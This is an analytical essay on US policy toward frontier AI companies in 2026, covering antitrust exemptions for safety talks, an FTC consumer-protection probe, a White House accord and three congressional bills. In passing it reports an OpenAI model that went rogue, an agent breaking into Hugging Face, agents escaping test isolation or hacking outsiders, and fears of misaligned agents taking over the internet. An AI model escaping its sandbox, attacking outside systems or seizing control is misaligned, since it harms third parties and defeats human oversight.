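Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), published on September 17. The article said the debate over AI safety had given the effort new significance, so the effort probably began before Amodei's essay. Cruz and Hawley, who rejected an exemption on the day of Ferguson's remarks, therefore didn't speak for the whole Senate. Because Congress passes a defense bill every year, the bill is a convenient place for measures that might fail on their own. Congress was still working on it on December 3, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

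The administration's public position hardened in early October. In mid-September, a senior official had wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. In early October, Law360 reported that the Trump administration was calling the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging". In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors away, so the phrase repeats Ferguson's charge that the companies want protection from challengers. Law360's headline attributes the phrase to the administration as a whole, whereas Ferguson had spoken only for himself, but it had no more legal force than his remarks.

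The accusation fits the companies' proposed regulations better than the exemption. In the bakery example, the third bakery could have entered the market under the pact alone, but the inspection fee kept it out.

Law360 described the companies as seeking a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The companies may have asked Congress and regulators for more than Amodei did in his footnote. But Godoy had also described Amodei's request more broadly than he made it. Three days after the essay, she called it a request for permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development, which covers the slowdown itself as well as the talks.

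The wider reading is defensible, because Amodei's plan allows for a voluntary agreement on pace. Officials can't easily judge a narrow waiver until someone writes down which talks it would cover.

### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior FTC official said the agency would formally demand information and compel executives to testify, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Reuters called the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

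CBS News reports that the FTC opened the investigation in the summer, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) adds that this was before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. The investigation was not a response to Amodei's request. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, so the FTC was already investigating AI companies when Ferguson spoke at Georgetown. The official told Reuters that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the break-in, but that the break-in made the issue more urgent.

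The legal basis for the investigation is the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and, separately, unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The investigation concerns the second ban, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarizes reports by CBS News and ABC News.

A company deceives customers if it makes a misleading claim that matters to their decisions. For example, if a developer advertises that it tests its agents in secure isolation but knows that some have escaped, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the company's internal records. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that harm. A practice could be unfair even if the developer never advertised anything. If an escaped agent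 steals private files from an outside website, for instance, the website's users could hardly have prevented it.

On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC is asking for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The incident records could reveal harm, and the marketing would show what the companies told their customers. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

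The role of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is less clear. Capelouto and Gold count METR among the targets, but the FTC can demand documents from organizations it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. METR's test results might show what developers knew about their models. Curi reports that demands to outside AI organizations would follow later. If developers expect the FTC to subpoena their evaluators, they may be less willing to show those evaluators embarrassing results, which would weaken the outside checks that Amodei's plan depends on.

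These accounts don't link the investigation to competition or to the alleged agreement to slow down. In an antitrust investigation, the FTC would probably request different material, such as messages between rivals about release dates. It could still open one if it came across such messages. An antitrust exemption wouldn't stop the current investigation, because deceiving customers would still be illegal.

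The investigation fits Ferguson's preference for pursuing concrete harm over regulating AI in advance. In late September he suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the agents hack someone, Reuters reported. Curi writes that Ferguson has also echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. His argument at Georgetown left out the danger, but his suspicion of the companies' requests doesn't mean he dismisses it.

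But the FTC's powers may be too weak to change how fast companies develop AI. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It usually has to obtain an order first, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In the earlier example of companies A and B, each earned $2 billion a year more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other did. An order to describe its safeguards honestly would probably cost a company much less than that.

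### The White House accord

The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulatory.

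Two months later, on December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These steps neither limit how fast a company may develop its models nor protect it from antitrust suits.

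The accord nevertheless comes close to granting part of what Amodei requested, which was that Washington either mediate safety talks or permit them. A White House process through which six companies adopt the same safety measures is at least a limited form of mediation. The accord also extends outside checks beyond the few companies that had promised to admit embedded evaluators. But an auditor may see much less than an embedded evaluator, and Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the company they check applies to auditors too.

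Whether the companies can lawfully coordinate through the accord depends on what they promise. Competitors that accept the same commitments together may well have made an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if the president was present. But promises to have safety teams and auditors don't restrict output, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold the agreement.

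If the companies also promised to wait three months between finishing a model and releasing it, they would be restricting output together. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, the White House's approval would not protect them without authority from Congress. The Berkeley rent case wouldn't clearly help them either, because a company can decline to join a voluntary accord.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could supply the missing authority, but only if officials followed its formal procedure, which a signing ceremony doesn't satisfy.

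The accord might still help the companies defend themselves under *Twombly*. If all six companies hire auditors in December, the White House deadline would explain that without a conspiracy, but it would not explain why they all delayed their next models.

Ferguson now helps run the administration's dealings with these companies. Curi reports that he co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created in the fall. In October, after an incident involving Anthropic and government systems, the task force announced that companies across the industry must report incidents immediately and fix the problems. If officials passed these reports on to other developers, that would meet some of the need for safety talks without an antitrust waiver.

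### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | How it could slow development |
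| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The government blocks a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The government refuses approval or takes a long time to give it |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | The government requires limits on how fast capabilities grow |

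None of these features is an antitrust exemption, though companies wouldn't need one to obey a limit set by law.

The SAFE AI Act is the most direct way to impose a slowdown. Requiring approval before release delays models but doesn't necessarily slow progress. Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months and approval takes three weeks. Customers get each model three weeks late, but they still get six a year. If approval took three months and the regulator reviewed the developer's models one at a time, customers would get four a year.

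If the law covers only model releases, a developer can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which is one of Amodei's main worries.

The draft SAFE AI Act's liability rule could slow companies down even if the regulator never set a limit. In the example of companies A and B, neither would race if racing also made it liable for an average of more than $2 billion a year in damage to outsiders, so they would need neither an agreement nor an exemption. Sacks, Bessent and Ferguson also want developers to be held responsible for harm.

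Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which may be too late for anyone who shares Amodei's fears. If the draft became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. That is ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei thinks badly aligned agents could become able to take over the internet. The delay strengthens the case for letting companies coordinate in the meantime, but Congress would have to pass an exemption for that too.

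Ferguson said at Georgetown that Trump would set the federal government's AI policy, and Trump has shown little enthusiasm for binding limits. On November 19 the president told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). If Trump vetoed one of the bills, Congress could enact it only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A narrow waiver for safety talks would add no regulation, so it could fit Trump's position more easily than a new regulator would. But its supporters would first have to overcome the administration's view that the companies are trying to shield themselves from competition.
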